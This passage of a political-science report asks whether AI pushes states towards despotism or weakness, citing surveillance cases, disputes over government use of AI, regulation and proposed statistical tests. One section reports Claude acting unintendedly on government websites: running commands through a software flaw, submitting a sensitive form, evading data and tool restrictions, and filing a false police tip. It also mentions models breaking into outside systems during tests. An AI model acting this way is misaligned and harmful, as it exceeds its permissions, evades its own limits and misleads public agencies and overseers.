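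British courts have had a more limited effect on facial recognition, improving how the police use it without stopping them from using far more of it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, because the rules left officers too much choice about whom to look for and where. The force changed its rules and kept using the technology. In August 2025 the Home Office announced ten new facial-recognition vans for seven police forces, and in December it started consulting on a legal framework for the technology.

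The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter* reports that police in India used facial recognition during mass youth protests over leaked exam papers, sending in vans with 360-degree cameras and comparing people's faces with police databases. Activists have challenged this in two court cases, including one before the Delhi High Court. Even if they win, the police will already have had the chance to identify the people who attended, and some of those people may stay away next time.

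In the United States, immigration agents have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify since 2025 to photograph people's faces and search for them in government databases. Several senators wrote to the immigration agency asking it to stop, but their letter had no legal force. No federal law specifically regulates how federal agents use facial recognition. Congress's ability to constrain the president also fell sharply in 2025. Agencies are now adopting these tools while one of the main checks on them is weaker, though AI did not cause that weakening.

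Elections remain a check in all these democracies, but they are infrequent, and voters rarely choose a government because of its policy on facial recognition. A new government also inherits the old one's databases and has the same reasons to keep them.

One of the main disputes over domestic surveillance in 2026 was between the US government and the AI company Anthropic. The Defense Department wanted to be able to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. In February the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the government's measures. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department and said that it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance.

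The words "any lawful purpose" matter because US law lets agencies buy some personal data, such as records of people's movements, that they might otherwise need a warrant to collect. These purchases were less of a threat when nobody had time to go through all the records. AI could combine them into a detailed account of almost anyone's life without any change in the law. Until Congress closes that legal gap, protection depends partly on the terms that a few companies are willing to put in their contracts, and a government that dislikes those terms can look for another supplier.

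## The argument that AI leaves states too weak

In its dispute with Anthropic, the US Defense Department had to bargain with a private company over what its software could do. That does not look much like a state about to dominate everyone else. Some writers expect AI to weaken states because individuals, companies and criminals will have it too. Their argument has four steps:

- Capable AI spreads to individuals, groups and companies faster than governments adopt it.
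- Those who have it can evade public bodies, overwhelm them or do their work better.
- Citizens turn to private services and stop treating the state as legitimate.
- Tax collection and law enforcement weaken, so public services get worse and more people leave them.

The last step feeds back into the third, so a small loss of capacity could grow into a large one.

### From better tools to an absent state

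Bullock and colleagues think the danger depends on private groups getting AGI before government agencies do. This is plausible, since agencies are slowed by procurement rules and old computer systems that start-ups and criminal gangs don't have. But when police forces in China wanted facial recognition, they bought it within months.

Some of the changes they expect could be harmless. They imagine organisations that run thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and outcompete traditional hierarchies. Agents could also bargain on people's behalf. If a factory's noise disturbs 200 neighbours, nobody today would negotiate compensation with each of them, so the council sets one noise limit. Agents might settle all 200 cases in an afternoon. The council would then do less without losing capacity, because it could still impose a limit if the deals broke down.

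Evasion is a more serious threat. People could use AI to hide on purpose, but billions of agents acting for their users could also hide a great deal unintentionally, because officials could not tell which transactions mattered. Bullock and colleagues point out that digital payments have already both helped and hindered enforcement. In India, the move from cash to electronic payments helped suppress black markets, while Bitcoin gave money launderers a new route even though it records every transaction publicly.

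Agencies could also fall behind because everything they oversee speeds up. In the worst cases, malicious groups could use AI to undermine elections, coordinate an insurgency or help stage a coup. Bullock and colleagues fear that all this would erode the social cohesion that democracies depend on. They do not say how far AI would have to spread for this to happen, or which agencies would fail first, and they accept that governments could use AI to manage the complexity it creates.

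An overloaded agency is still far from an absent state, and the last two steps of the argument are the weakest. Many families in rich countries pay for private schools or doctors and still pay tax, because employers deduct it from their wages. Margaret Levi's idea of quasi-voluntary compliance gives the argument some support, since someone who lost their savings to a fraudster and got no help from the police may be less willing to declare cash income. But a tax office that automatically audits every return depends less on taxpayers' goodwill.

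The corridor model suggests that countries with weak states are most at risk. In the worked example, where state and society follow the same equations, a state is safe however powerful society becomes only if its capacity is above about 0.38. The weak-state country that a technology shock moved into the corridor, at (0.50, 0.20), leaves it again if AI adds 0.25 to society's power, because its state falls too far behind to keep competing. A test should therefore look first at countries like Honduras and Haiti. Nearly all the evidence from 2026 comes from the United States, Europe, Canada and Australia, where the theory gives the least reason to expect an absent state.

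### Companies that found flaws in encryption

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank payments, medical records and state secrets private. In 2026, AI companies' models began to find weaknesses in it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It also described a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

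Later discoveries did affect systems in use. On 2 December, three US agencies, including the code-breaking National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had told them of weaknesses in some current cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption at once.

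In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. It said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, had consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and would not publish their methods. Outsiders could only guess how serious the problem was. Bitcoin fell sharply, and Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) write in *The world is not ending* that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the threat from the week's mixed messages.

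The government had been trying to slow the research for some time. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, cites anonymous sources who said that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic had held back since October, and Google's work had stopped in November. The NSA is also considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, is less sure that every company paused.

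This is the clearest case so far of companies with an ability that a government badly wanted to control, but it is poor evidence of a weak state. The companies went to the government first and apparently stopped when asked, though no law required them to. The NSA may even have known of the weaknesses already, since its best tools are secret. Its urgent advice for its own networks suggests that it did not, or that it expected rivals to find them soon.

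The NSA's influence may not last. In the 1990s the US government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption programs. Asking companies for restraint works while a few of them have the most capable models, but it would work much less well if hundreds, some of them abroad, could make the same discoveries.

### Whose power is it?

An AI company is outside the state and can constrain it, as Anthropic did over mass surveillance, so it seems to be part of society's power. But union members can vote out their leaders, while an AI company's customers can only leave, and other citizens cannot even do that. The public had no vote on Anthropic's refusal or on OpenAI's separate agreement with the Defense Department.

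The power that comes with owning a company can also move towards the state, as it did when businessmen close to the Kremlin took control of the social network VK. The network and its users stayed much the same.

Excluding every organisation that ordinary people do not control would be too strict. Readers do not control newspapers, yet the press belongs on society's side because anyone can use what it prints against the government. Similarly, an AI company strengthens society when it sells a union the same model it sells a ministry. The encryption discoveries were different because only the companies and the government had the details. A sensible rule is to count what people outside the state can use and leave out what a company keeps for itself.

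The corridor graph then cannot show what is left out. In the worked example, the strong-state country is at (0.30, 0.90) after its technology shock and is heading for despotism. Suppose it also has an AI company whose private capabilities are worth 0.10 on the same scale.

| How a researcher treats the company | Country's position | Apparent destination |
|---|---|---|
| As part of society | (0.40, 0.90) | Inclusive state |
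| As part of the state | (0.30, 1.00) | Despotic state |
| Left out | (0.30, 0.90) | Despotic state |

If the company is loyal to the government, the first row is badly wrong, because the people's own power is still 0.30 and falling. If the company shields people from the government, the other two rows may be too pessimistic. The right answer depends on whom the company supports, which neither axis measures and which may change from year to year.

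Adding a third axis for companies would help only partly. State and society could be evenly matched while both were far behind the companies, and the existing theory makes no prediction about such a country. A model with three players would also need rules for alliances, since any two could combine against the third.

Companies were a third power long before AI. At the start of the nineteenth century the East India Company had an army larger than Britain's and ruled much of India. It was the state to the Indians it taxed, but in Britain it was a rich private interest that Parliament brought under control in stages between 1773 and 1858. The same company could therefore belong on different axes in different countries, as an American AI company might today.

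### Government websites, courts and fraud

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that its model Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended, including sites belonging to federal, state and local government in the United States. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits on its own tools.

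Anthropic judged the effects minimal and much less serious than the incidents it disclosed in July and September, in which its models broke into outside systems during security tests. It notified each agency and briefed the White House. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems.

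One form was a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called it unacceptable that the tip took two months to be detected and reported. The tip did little harm, because it had been marked as spam. No person or group gained power over the state in any of these cases, so they are not examples of the shift that Bullock and colleagues describe. They show that AI agents can easily misuse public websites built for people, and that a government agency may depend on the AI company to tell it what happened.

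Courts provide the closest thing to a measurement. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* describes a Stanford University study of civil lawsuits filed in 2026 in California's Santa Clara and San Francisco counties. Excluding debt collection cases, more than a third showed signs of AI use. In the 2025–26 financial year, Australia's Federal Court assigned judges 861 proceedings brought by people representing themselves, up from 477 the year before.

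Neither figure shows that AI has increased the courts' workload. Some of the Californians would have sued anyway and written the papers themselves, and EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) notes that the court's figures do not link the 80% rise to AI. But judges do complain of a burden. Mach's *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (2026) reports that Susan Griffin, an appeal judge in British Columbia, said in October that AI had created problems for access to justice. A month earlier, three Florida appeal judges had criticised a family lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments", according to Wilkins's *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (2026).

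Even a small increase in filings could matter to a busy court. If a court can decide 1,000 cases a year and receives 950, a 10% rise caused by AI would bring it 1,045, and its backlog would grow by 45 cases a year. After five years, a new case would wait nearly three months before a judge reached it. But some of the extra cases may come from tenants or workers who could never afford a lawyer, so society's power would have grown too. On the corridor graph, the country would move right and slightly down, and whether people were freer would depend on how many of the new cases deserved a hearing. The court could also use AI to sort the cases.

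The evidence on cybercrime includes more warnings than measurements. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* covers a joint statement warning that governments and companies had months, not years, to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies gave a similar warning in August about hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure. These forecasts come from people who know the technology well, though some of the companies also sell security products.

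Americans' reported losses to internet crime grew faster before ChatGPT was widely available than in the two years after, so the rise since 2022 is not by itself evidence of an effect of AI. According to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, losses were $3.5 billion in 2019, $10.3 billion in 2022 and $16.6 billion in 2024. They grew by about 43% a year in the first period and about 27% a year in the second. These figures don't rule out an effect, because many victims never report a fraud and today's most capable agents did not exist in 2024.

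The evidence for the absent-state argument is therefore very thin, consisting mostly of warnings, isolated incidents and a workload that may or may not come from AI. No study has traced an absent state, or even a measurable fall in a country's overall state capacity, to AI. Absent states were already hard to find in some older data, since Çule and Fulton found no such group among post-communist countries.

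### Signs that governments keep control

Governments have meanwhile given themselves new powers over AI companies. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the European Union and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

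Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, over the agents that had broken into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, including the tests in which these accidents happened. If they are right, the Commission has strong powers over the models that companies sell but weak ones over such tests.

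The American states have gone further than the federal government:

| Law | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

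The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts New York's maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.2% of a company's revenue. Disclosure may matter more than the fines, because a regulator that learns of a critical safety incident within three days depends less on a company's goodwill. But a false tip to the police would probably not count as such an incident.

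Congress has passed no comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

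New laws are only weak evidence of state capacity, since a state can pass laws it can't enforce. A completed European investigation that changed how a company tested its agents would be much better evidence, as would a regulator's discovery of a serious incident before the company reported it.

The strongest control on AI in the United States may be the least visible. VandeHei reports that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and approves of it. These reviews count against the claim that AI companies have escaped the control of the American state. But their secrecy also shields them from courts, newspapers and voters who might object to how officials use them, which is a bad sign for the balance between state capacity and civil liberty.

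### How both arguments could hold at once

AI could make a state better at watching its people and worse at regulating its companies, because state capacity consists of several abilities that can change independently. Police can buy facial recognition as a finished product and use it on people who have little say in the decision. A regulator has to understand a model that its maker knows far better, and may lose its best staff to the company it inspects. A broad index of state capacity might show no change if the gain and the loss cancelled out.

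The two arguments make opposite assumptions about whether a government can tax the profits from AI. A government needs that revenue to do without its citizens' taxes, while an absent state becomes likely only if the government can't collect it. Both arguments could still be partly right about the same country, because a government may control companies firmly in some matters and hardly at all in others. For example, American officials apparently persuaded three companies to halt research that bore on national security, while Congress had yet to pass a law on frontier AI.

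Protecting against a state that is too weak can increase the risk of one that is too powerful, and vice versa. Bullock and colleagues expect convincing fake people to make stronger identity checks necessary, and warn that these checks could turn into constant tracking. They also recommend technology that protects privacy from the state, and accept that it would hinder legitimate policing. They suggest letting officials bypass it only in narrowly defined circumstances, which would need courts or legislators strong enough to enforce the limits.

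Where those checks are weak, fear of disorder could lead people to accept surveillance they would otherwise resist. A government might fail to stop fraudsters who imitate people's relatives over the phone, then require everyone to prove their identity before going online. The fraudsters might move abroad and carry on, while the police kept a record of what everyone else did. The state could then coerce people more easily without protecting them any better from each other.

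## Indicators and tests that could detect a shift

A broad index would barely change if a state became better at coercion but no better at protection. Researchers need indicators that change while a country is drifting towards the edge of the corridor, before its state has become despotic or absent. To attribute the drift to AI, they also need to compare places that AI reached at different times or to different degrees.

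### What makes a good indicator

A good indicator of drift has five properties:

- It changes before the type of state does. A jailed opposition leader is a late sign. A union that stops calling strikes because the police know its organisers is an early one.
- It has room to change, so it is not already near the top or bottom of its scale in most countries.
- It belongs to one side of the balance and does not rise merely because the other side has fallen.
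- New figures appear at least once a year.
- Governments and companies cannot easily improve it without changing what they do.

None of the standard indices has all five.

| Index | Latest data | Main weakness as an early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson and Sigman, state capacity | 2015 | Too old, and merges policing with every other ability |
| O'Reilly and Murphy, state capacity | 2021 | Too old, and can fall when a police state gets stronger |
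| V-Dem, control of territory | 2025 | Established states are already near the top |
| V-Dem, core civil society | 2025 | Mostly reflects how the state behaves |
| V-Dem, civil liberties | 2025 | Measures the outcome, which may change late |
| Freedom House, *Freedom in the World* | 2025 | Also measures the outcome |

O'Reilly and Murphy's data were more current than Hanson and Sigman's, but according to the Quality of Government Institute's *O'Reilly & Murphy's State Capacity Index*, the series ends in 2021, the year before ChatGPT. V-Dem is the best up-to-date source. Nord and colleagues report that it covers 202 countries and territories and more than 600 attributes of democracy, so a researcher can choose individual ratings that measure either state capacity or civil liberty instead of relying on the ready-made indices.

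A single rating can miss small changes in a country that already scores near the maximum. When Songhori compared a language model's scores for society's power with V-Dem's civil society index, the rank correlation was 0.89 for China and −0.10 for the United States. V-Dem's American score had been high and nearly flat, so there was little variation for the model's scores to track. If AI slightly weakened American unions and campaign groups, the index would probably not show it.

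### Ten candidates

Better indicators would mostly have to come from administrative records, court files and surveys. The table lists ten, with the direction of change in each that would be a warning.

| Indicator | Warning sign | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protests per unit of outside provocation | Despotic drift if it falls | People react less to the same grievance | Subsidies may soften the grievance, or censors may cut news of protests |
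| AI-assisted decisions that people can appeal | Despotic drift if the share falls | Officials are escaping outside checks | The right may exist only on paper |
| Surveillance contracts per person | Despotic drift if they rise | Police are gaining capacity | Contracts may be secret, or the equipment unused |
| Staff needed per enforcement action | Despotic drift if it falls | Rulers depend on fewer people | It may be ordinary efficiency |
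| Revenue from taxes on wages and sales | Despotic drift if the share falls | The government needs its people's work less | Oil prices and tax reforms also change it |
| Online services that require an official identity check | Despotic drift if the share rises | Police could identify any speaker | The checks may really protect children |
| AI use by unions, newspapers and courts, relative to the police | Despotic drift if it falls | Society is adapting more slowly | Wide use may still be trivial use |
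| Tax collected as a share of tax owed | Absent drift if it falls | The state is losing the ability to enforce | Tax offices estimate what is owed themselves |
| Reported cybercrimes that police solve | Absent drift if the share falls | Criminals are outrunning the police | Victims may simply be reporting more |
| Regulators' orders that firms obey on time | Absent drift if the share falls | Companies are escaping the state | Regulators may avoid orders that firms would resist |

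Protest per unit of provocation comes closest to measuring society's potential power, which a count of protests misses. Suppose fuel prices jumped once in 2020 and 40 protests followed, then jumped by the same amount twice in 2026 and 50 protests followed. The count rose by a quarter, but the response to each price rise fell from 40 protests to 25. The study of Chinese facial recognition used the weather in much the same way. A worldwide price shock is easier to compare across countries, although governments differ in how much they shield people from it.

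A right of appeal matters only if appeals can succeed. If a benefits agency makes 100,000 AI-assisted decisions a year, all open to appeal, and a tribunal overturns 50, either the software is very accurate or the tribunal rarely accepts valid appeals. An outside auditor could settle the question by rechecking 1,000 random decisions. If 40 were wrong, that would imply about 4,000 wrong decisions a year, of which appeals had reversed 50.

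The number of staff per enforcement action is the best available measure of whether a ruler can manage without people's cooperation. It also helps show whether a police force uses what it buys. Beraja and colleagues took purchases of better cameras and changes in police hiring as evidence that Chinese departments were not buying facial recognition only for show. But a fall in this number is not a bad sign on its own. If a tax office needs half as many inspectors per audit and anyone can contest the result, little has changed for taxpayers.

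Unlike tax revenue, the share of owed tax that a government collects doesn't fall simply because the government cuts rates. If people owe 100 and pay 90, and the government then cuts rates by a fifth, they owe 80 and pay 72. Revenue has fallen by a fifth, but the share collected is still 90%. However, the amount owed is an estimate, usually based on a sample of audits. Better AI audits might find undeclared income that the tax office had not known about, which would raise the estimate and lower the share because the state had become more capable.

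The share of orders that firms obey can mislead as a measure of state capacity, because a regulator may score higher by issuing fewer orders. A regulator that issues 20 orders and sees firms obey 19 scores 95%, while one that issues 60 and sees firms obey 45 scores 75% but achieves more. Researchers would need to publish the number of orders along with the share.

It is important to choose the indicators now and keep them fixed. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the bias that results from choosing them later. An index of threats to American democracy began in 2025, and its makers scored earlier years by checking which of their 2025 questions had already come true. Because the questions reflected the dangers of 2025, earlier years looked safer than they were. A list of AI indicators drawn up after a scandal would have the same bias.

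### Who actually uses AI

The best-known worldwide record of AI surveillance is an index by the political scientist Steven Feldstein. The latest edition, Feldstein (2022), in *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, covers 179 countries and found that at least 97 of them used AI or big data for public surveillance:

| Type of surveillance | Countries |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition in public places | 78 |
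| Smart policing, such as crime prediction | 69 |
| Smart or safe cities, with networks of sensors | 64 |
| Monitoring of social media | 38 |

*Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein 2022) notes that 52 of the 97 countries the index lists as having AI surveillance technology were democracies. Having the technology is therefore a very poor sign of despotism. The index records what governments have, so it does not distinguish lawful from unlawful uses.

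This makes it useful as a measure of exposure before generative AI, but much less useful for tracking change. It records only whether a country has each type of system, so a country's entry would stay the same if its government expanded facial recognition from one city to fifty. It also leaves out border gates and private surveillance.

Private systems matter because police can use them too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examines Flock Safety, an American company that sells number-plate readers, and argues that scattered deployments spread responsibility among so many parties that nobody is clearly accountable for the whole network. Counting only national contracts would miss a network like this.

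Contracts also vary widely in size. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) analyses data on the Chinese telecoms company Huawei that include 153 projects worth about $1.6 billion in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. The median recipient got $1.2 million, and Indonesia got $391 million. In 2015 Uganda's president accepted a system with 20 cameras at 10 points in Kampala. A yes-or-no measure would treat Uganda's 20 cameras the same as Indonesia's national telecoms equipment.

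Governments can also buy systems they cannot use without help. Ugandan police installed spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, a musician and leading opponent of the president, but could intercept his messages only with help from Huawei engineers who shared their office. Use, such as the number of searches police run per month, would be a better measure of exposure than purchases. Few governments publish such figures. Huawei's contract in Mauritius required the police to invoke confidentiality when civil society groups asked about it.

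Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net* scores countries' online liberty out of 100 using 21 questions. It covers the freedoms that AI surveillance would most directly affect. The latest edition, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), reports that internet freedom fell for the sixteenth year in a row, worsening in 16 countries and improving in 8 between June 2025 and May 2026.

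Freedom House paused its coverage of 34 countries for this edition and assessed only 38, chosen to represent different regions and regime types. Most of the large changes had causes other than AI. Iran had the steepest fall, because the government cut off the internet for 20 days during mass protests in January and for about 88 days after the United States and Israel attacked in February. Bangladesh improved most, as an interim government continued its reforms after an uprising.

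A test that looked only at police technology would miss two developments in the report. By June 2026, ten of the 38 countries had proposed or passed laws that require social media or similar services to check users' ages. A Turkish bill would do this through the government's identity portal, which would tie every account to a real name. In the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí, the authorities used a new law against AI impersonation to arrest two online journalists, apparently for reporting on a video that the governor called AI-generated. In that case AI reduced people's freedom by giving officials a pretext, and the police did not need any AI themselves.

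### Separating AI from everything else

Researchers cannot tell whether AI shifts the balance from benchmark scores alone, which measure how well AI models do on standard tests. A model gets the same score in Norway and Nigeria, so there is only one number per year for the whole world. That gives six numbers from 2020 to 2025, a period that also included a pandemic, high inflation and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. If freedom fell as scores rose, any of these events could be the reason, as could the decline in freedom that had started before 2020.

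The missing ingredient is variation between countries. One way to get it is to multiply capability by exposure:

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + bₜ + β(Cₜ × Eᵢ) + other factors

yᵢₜ is the freedom score of country i in year t, and Cₜ is the capability of AI in that year. Eᵢ is how exposed the country was before AI became powerful, for example networked police cameras per person in 2019. The constant aᵢ covers lasting differences between countries, and bₜ covers everything that affects all countries in the same year. The number of interest is β.

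Suppose capability rises from 0 to 1. A country with exposure of 0.8 loses 0.05 on the freedom score, and a country with exposure of 0.2 loses 0.02. The extra exposure of 0.6 goes with an extra loss of 0.03, so β is −0.05. That accounts for 0.04 of the first country's loss and 0.01 of the second's. The remaining 0.01 is the same in both countries and is treated as the effect of other worldwide causes. If AI caused part of that shared loss, for instance through propaganda that spread across borders, β would not capture it.

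Exposure has to be measured before the period of interest, because governments buy surveillance when they expect trouble. The method also assumes that heavily exposed countries would otherwise have followed the same path as the rest, but governments with many cameras in 2019 may already have been tightening control.

Access to the most capable models may begin to vary. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) mentions that in June 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Researchers could treat a sudden order like this as a natural experiment, because it has little to do with politics in countries such as Kenya or Peru. This would work only if access stayed closed long enough to have an effect and people could not easily switch to another company's model.

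### Staggered purchases

Another source of variation is that governments buy technology in different years. Carter and Carter used this to study Huawei's projects. They estimated the common trends in digital repression from countries without such projects, then used each buyer's earlier years to measure how closely it had followed those trends. From this they projected how much digital repression the buyer would have had without Huawei, and they treated the difference between the projected and actual levels as the effect.

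Comparing each buyer with every other country, including earlier buyers, can give badly wrong results. Suppose repression rises by 0.1 a year in any country that has bought the technology. If one country buys in 2010 and another in 2015, repression rises by 0.2 in both between 2015 and 2017, so the comparison wrongly suggests that the second purchase had no effect.

The table gives results from Carter and Carter (2024), *Online Appendix*, for countries that received at least $1 million. Countries that score below 0.5 on V-Dem's electoral democracy index are counted as autocracies. Higher numbers mean more repression. For scale, autocracies scored about 2.1 points higher than democracies on internet filtering in 2000.

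| Outcome | Effect in autocracies | Effect in democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | 0.36 | 0.03 (could be chance) |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.40 | −0.19 (could be chance) |
| Monitoring of social media | 0.39 | 0.23 (could be chance) |
| Arrests for political content online | 0.17 (could be chance) | −0.30 (could be chance) |

Carter and Carter conclude that the technology helps autocracies repress people but has no such effect in democracies, where courts, legislatures and the press hinder it. Their example is Costa Rica, the fourth-largest recipient, whose president quietly set up a unit that compiled citizens' confidential data. Prosecutors raided the presidential offices in 2020, and the unit soon ceased to exist.

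The evidence is strong for filtering and shutdowns, which increase in autocracies under two statistical methods. It is much weaker for social media monitoring, the outcome closest to AI surveillance. Under the second method, the effect on monitoring in autocracies almost disappears. If the dividing line between autocracy and democracy moves from 0.5 to 0.33, monitoring clearly increases among the democracies, by 0.39. The protection that Carter and Carter describe may therefore hold for well-established democracies but not for countries that only just qualify.

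The difference between regimes fits the corridor theory, but like the earlier study of surveillance imports, it is only a partial test because the societies it compares are not equally powerful. A researcher could run a better test on the same data by grouping countries by their V-Dem rating for participation in independent organisations, then checking within each group whether Huawei's projects did more harm where the state was already more capable.

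Most of this equipment was not AI, since communications projects made up about 90% of its value and the data end in 2017. Some contracts are also secret, and Carter and Carter argue that countries with unrecorded contracts are counted among the comparison countries, so the true effect is larger than their estimates. That is reasonable, but journalists may be more likely to uncover contracts in countries already known for repression, which would make the estimates too high.

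The timing of purchases is the study's main weakness. Governments may buy surveillance because they have already decided on a crackdown, and comparing them with their own earlier years cannot rule that out. But some of Huawei's sales followed events in China. After the financial crisis the Chinese government wanted state firms to find work abroad, and in 2014 and 2015 the expansion of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's foreign infrastructure programme, accounted for 36% of the transfers to sub-Saharan Africa. A study that relied only on the timing of these two events, multiplied by a measure of each country's existing ties with China, would be more convincing.

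### Placebo technologies

A placebo test looks at a technology that arrives in similar places and at similar times to police AI but should not help police repress anyone. If repression changes just as much after that technology arrives, the change cannot be attributed to police AI. The study of Chinese cities used facial recognition in hospitals and schools as its placebo.

Carter and Carter tested internet access, broadband and telephones as placebos and found no effect on repression. Internet access makes a good placebo because its estimated effect on filtering in autocracies is close to zero, with a margin of error narrow enough to rule out an effect as large as Huawei's. Broadband is nearly useless as a placebo because its margin of error is so wide that even an effect larger than Huawei's would fit the data.

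Carter and Carter also checked whether other Chinese projects appeared to increase repression, because V-Dem's experts might assume that a country with many Chinese contracts spies on its people. They report no evidence of any effect, but five of the 24 estimates in their table are statistically significant, when chance alone should produce about one. In autocracies, Chinese official finance in general was associated with more arrests for online content, and the estimate of 0.19 is as large as the Huawei effect. Some of that finance may have paid for Huawei's own projects, since both sets of figures come from the same research group. The association may also mean that closeness to China, or the experts' view of it, explains part of the Huawei effect.

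So they repeated the analysis with *Freedom on the Net*. Scores fell by about 3 points out of 100 among autocracies that received at least $1 million and rose by about 2 among democracies. The sample was only around 300 country-years, and Freedom House's analysts may share the opinions of V-Dem's experts. A direct measure of repression, such as the number of hours a network was down, would be a stronger check.

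A test of AI could use ordinary office software, or the AI that hospitals use to read scans, as a placebo. It should also try false purchase dates. If a purchase in 2024 appears to have reduced freedom in 2021, the buyer was already following a different trend before the purchase.

### How large a shift must be

Even a well-designed test will miss an effect that is small compared with the ordinary changes in countries' scores. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would usually find, and for a comparison of two groups it is

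MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of countries in the two groups, and σ is the standard deviation of the changes in their scores. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of studies with no effect, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of finding an effect of this size.

If a study covers 170 countries, half of them exposed to AI, and σ is 0.08 for five-year changes on an index from 0 to 1, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.08 × 0.153, or about 0.034. The even split is realistic, since Feldstein found AI surveillance in just over half of the countries his index covered.

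The value of σ is an assumption. If it were 0.05, the minimum detectable effect would be about 0.021, and if it were 0.12, about 0.052. Real changes are also less evenly spread than the formula assumes. International IDEA's *Global State of Democracy 2025* (2025) found that only two countries improved on equality between social groups from 2019 to 2024, while 16 declined. When most countries change little and a few change a lot, the result depends heavily on whether those few were exposed.

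An effect of 0.034 would be large. The average country's liberal democracy score has fallen by only about 0.04 since 2012, so in five years AI would have to lower scores in the exposed countries by nearly as much as all causes combined lowered the average score in thirteen.

The minimum detectable effect, 0.43 standard deviations, is larger than the effects of earlier technologies. East Germany's informers reduced trust by 0.1 standard deviations, and VK raised the chance of protest by 0.13. Those figures describe people and cities, so the comparison is rough, but detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations between countries would take more than 3,000 countries. The minimum for *Freedom on the Net* is even higher, at 0.91 standard deviations with 38 countries, half of them exposed, compared with 0.66 when it covered 72.

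There are only about 200 countries, so researchers need to study cities, districts or police forces to detect effects of this size. They can also choose outcomes that the technology affects more directly. Carter and Carter found an effect partly because they studied internet filtering and shutdowns rather than democracy as a whole.

### When countries move in opposite directions

The corridor model predicts that the same technology will harm some countries and free others. Suppose that AI lowers the scores of 30% of exposed countries by 0.10, raises those of 10% by 0.10 and leaves the rest unchanged. The average effect is −0.03 + 0.01, or −0.02. AI has changed the scores of four exposed countries in ten, but the average effect is well below the 0.034 that the study can reliably detect. The study would have about a 30% chance of finding it.

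Movements in both directions are normal, and Freedom House counted dozens of each in 2025.

One remedy is to compare how widely the changes are spread, since AI has made the exposed countries differ more from one another. In this example the standard deviation of the changes would be 0.10 in the exposed countries and 0.08 in the others. A test for a difference in spread would detect this a little over half the time, more often than the test of averages. But it would work badly if a few extreme cases dominated the data, and it would show only that AI had mattered, not where or in which direction.

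Countries where the state is already well ahead of society are worth looking at separately, because under the model those are the ones that a pro-state technology should push out of the corridor. Suppose these make up a third of the sample, with 28 exposed countries and 28 others. About 25 exposed countries in the whole sample fall by 0.10, and the benefit of the split depends on how many of those 25 are in this group.

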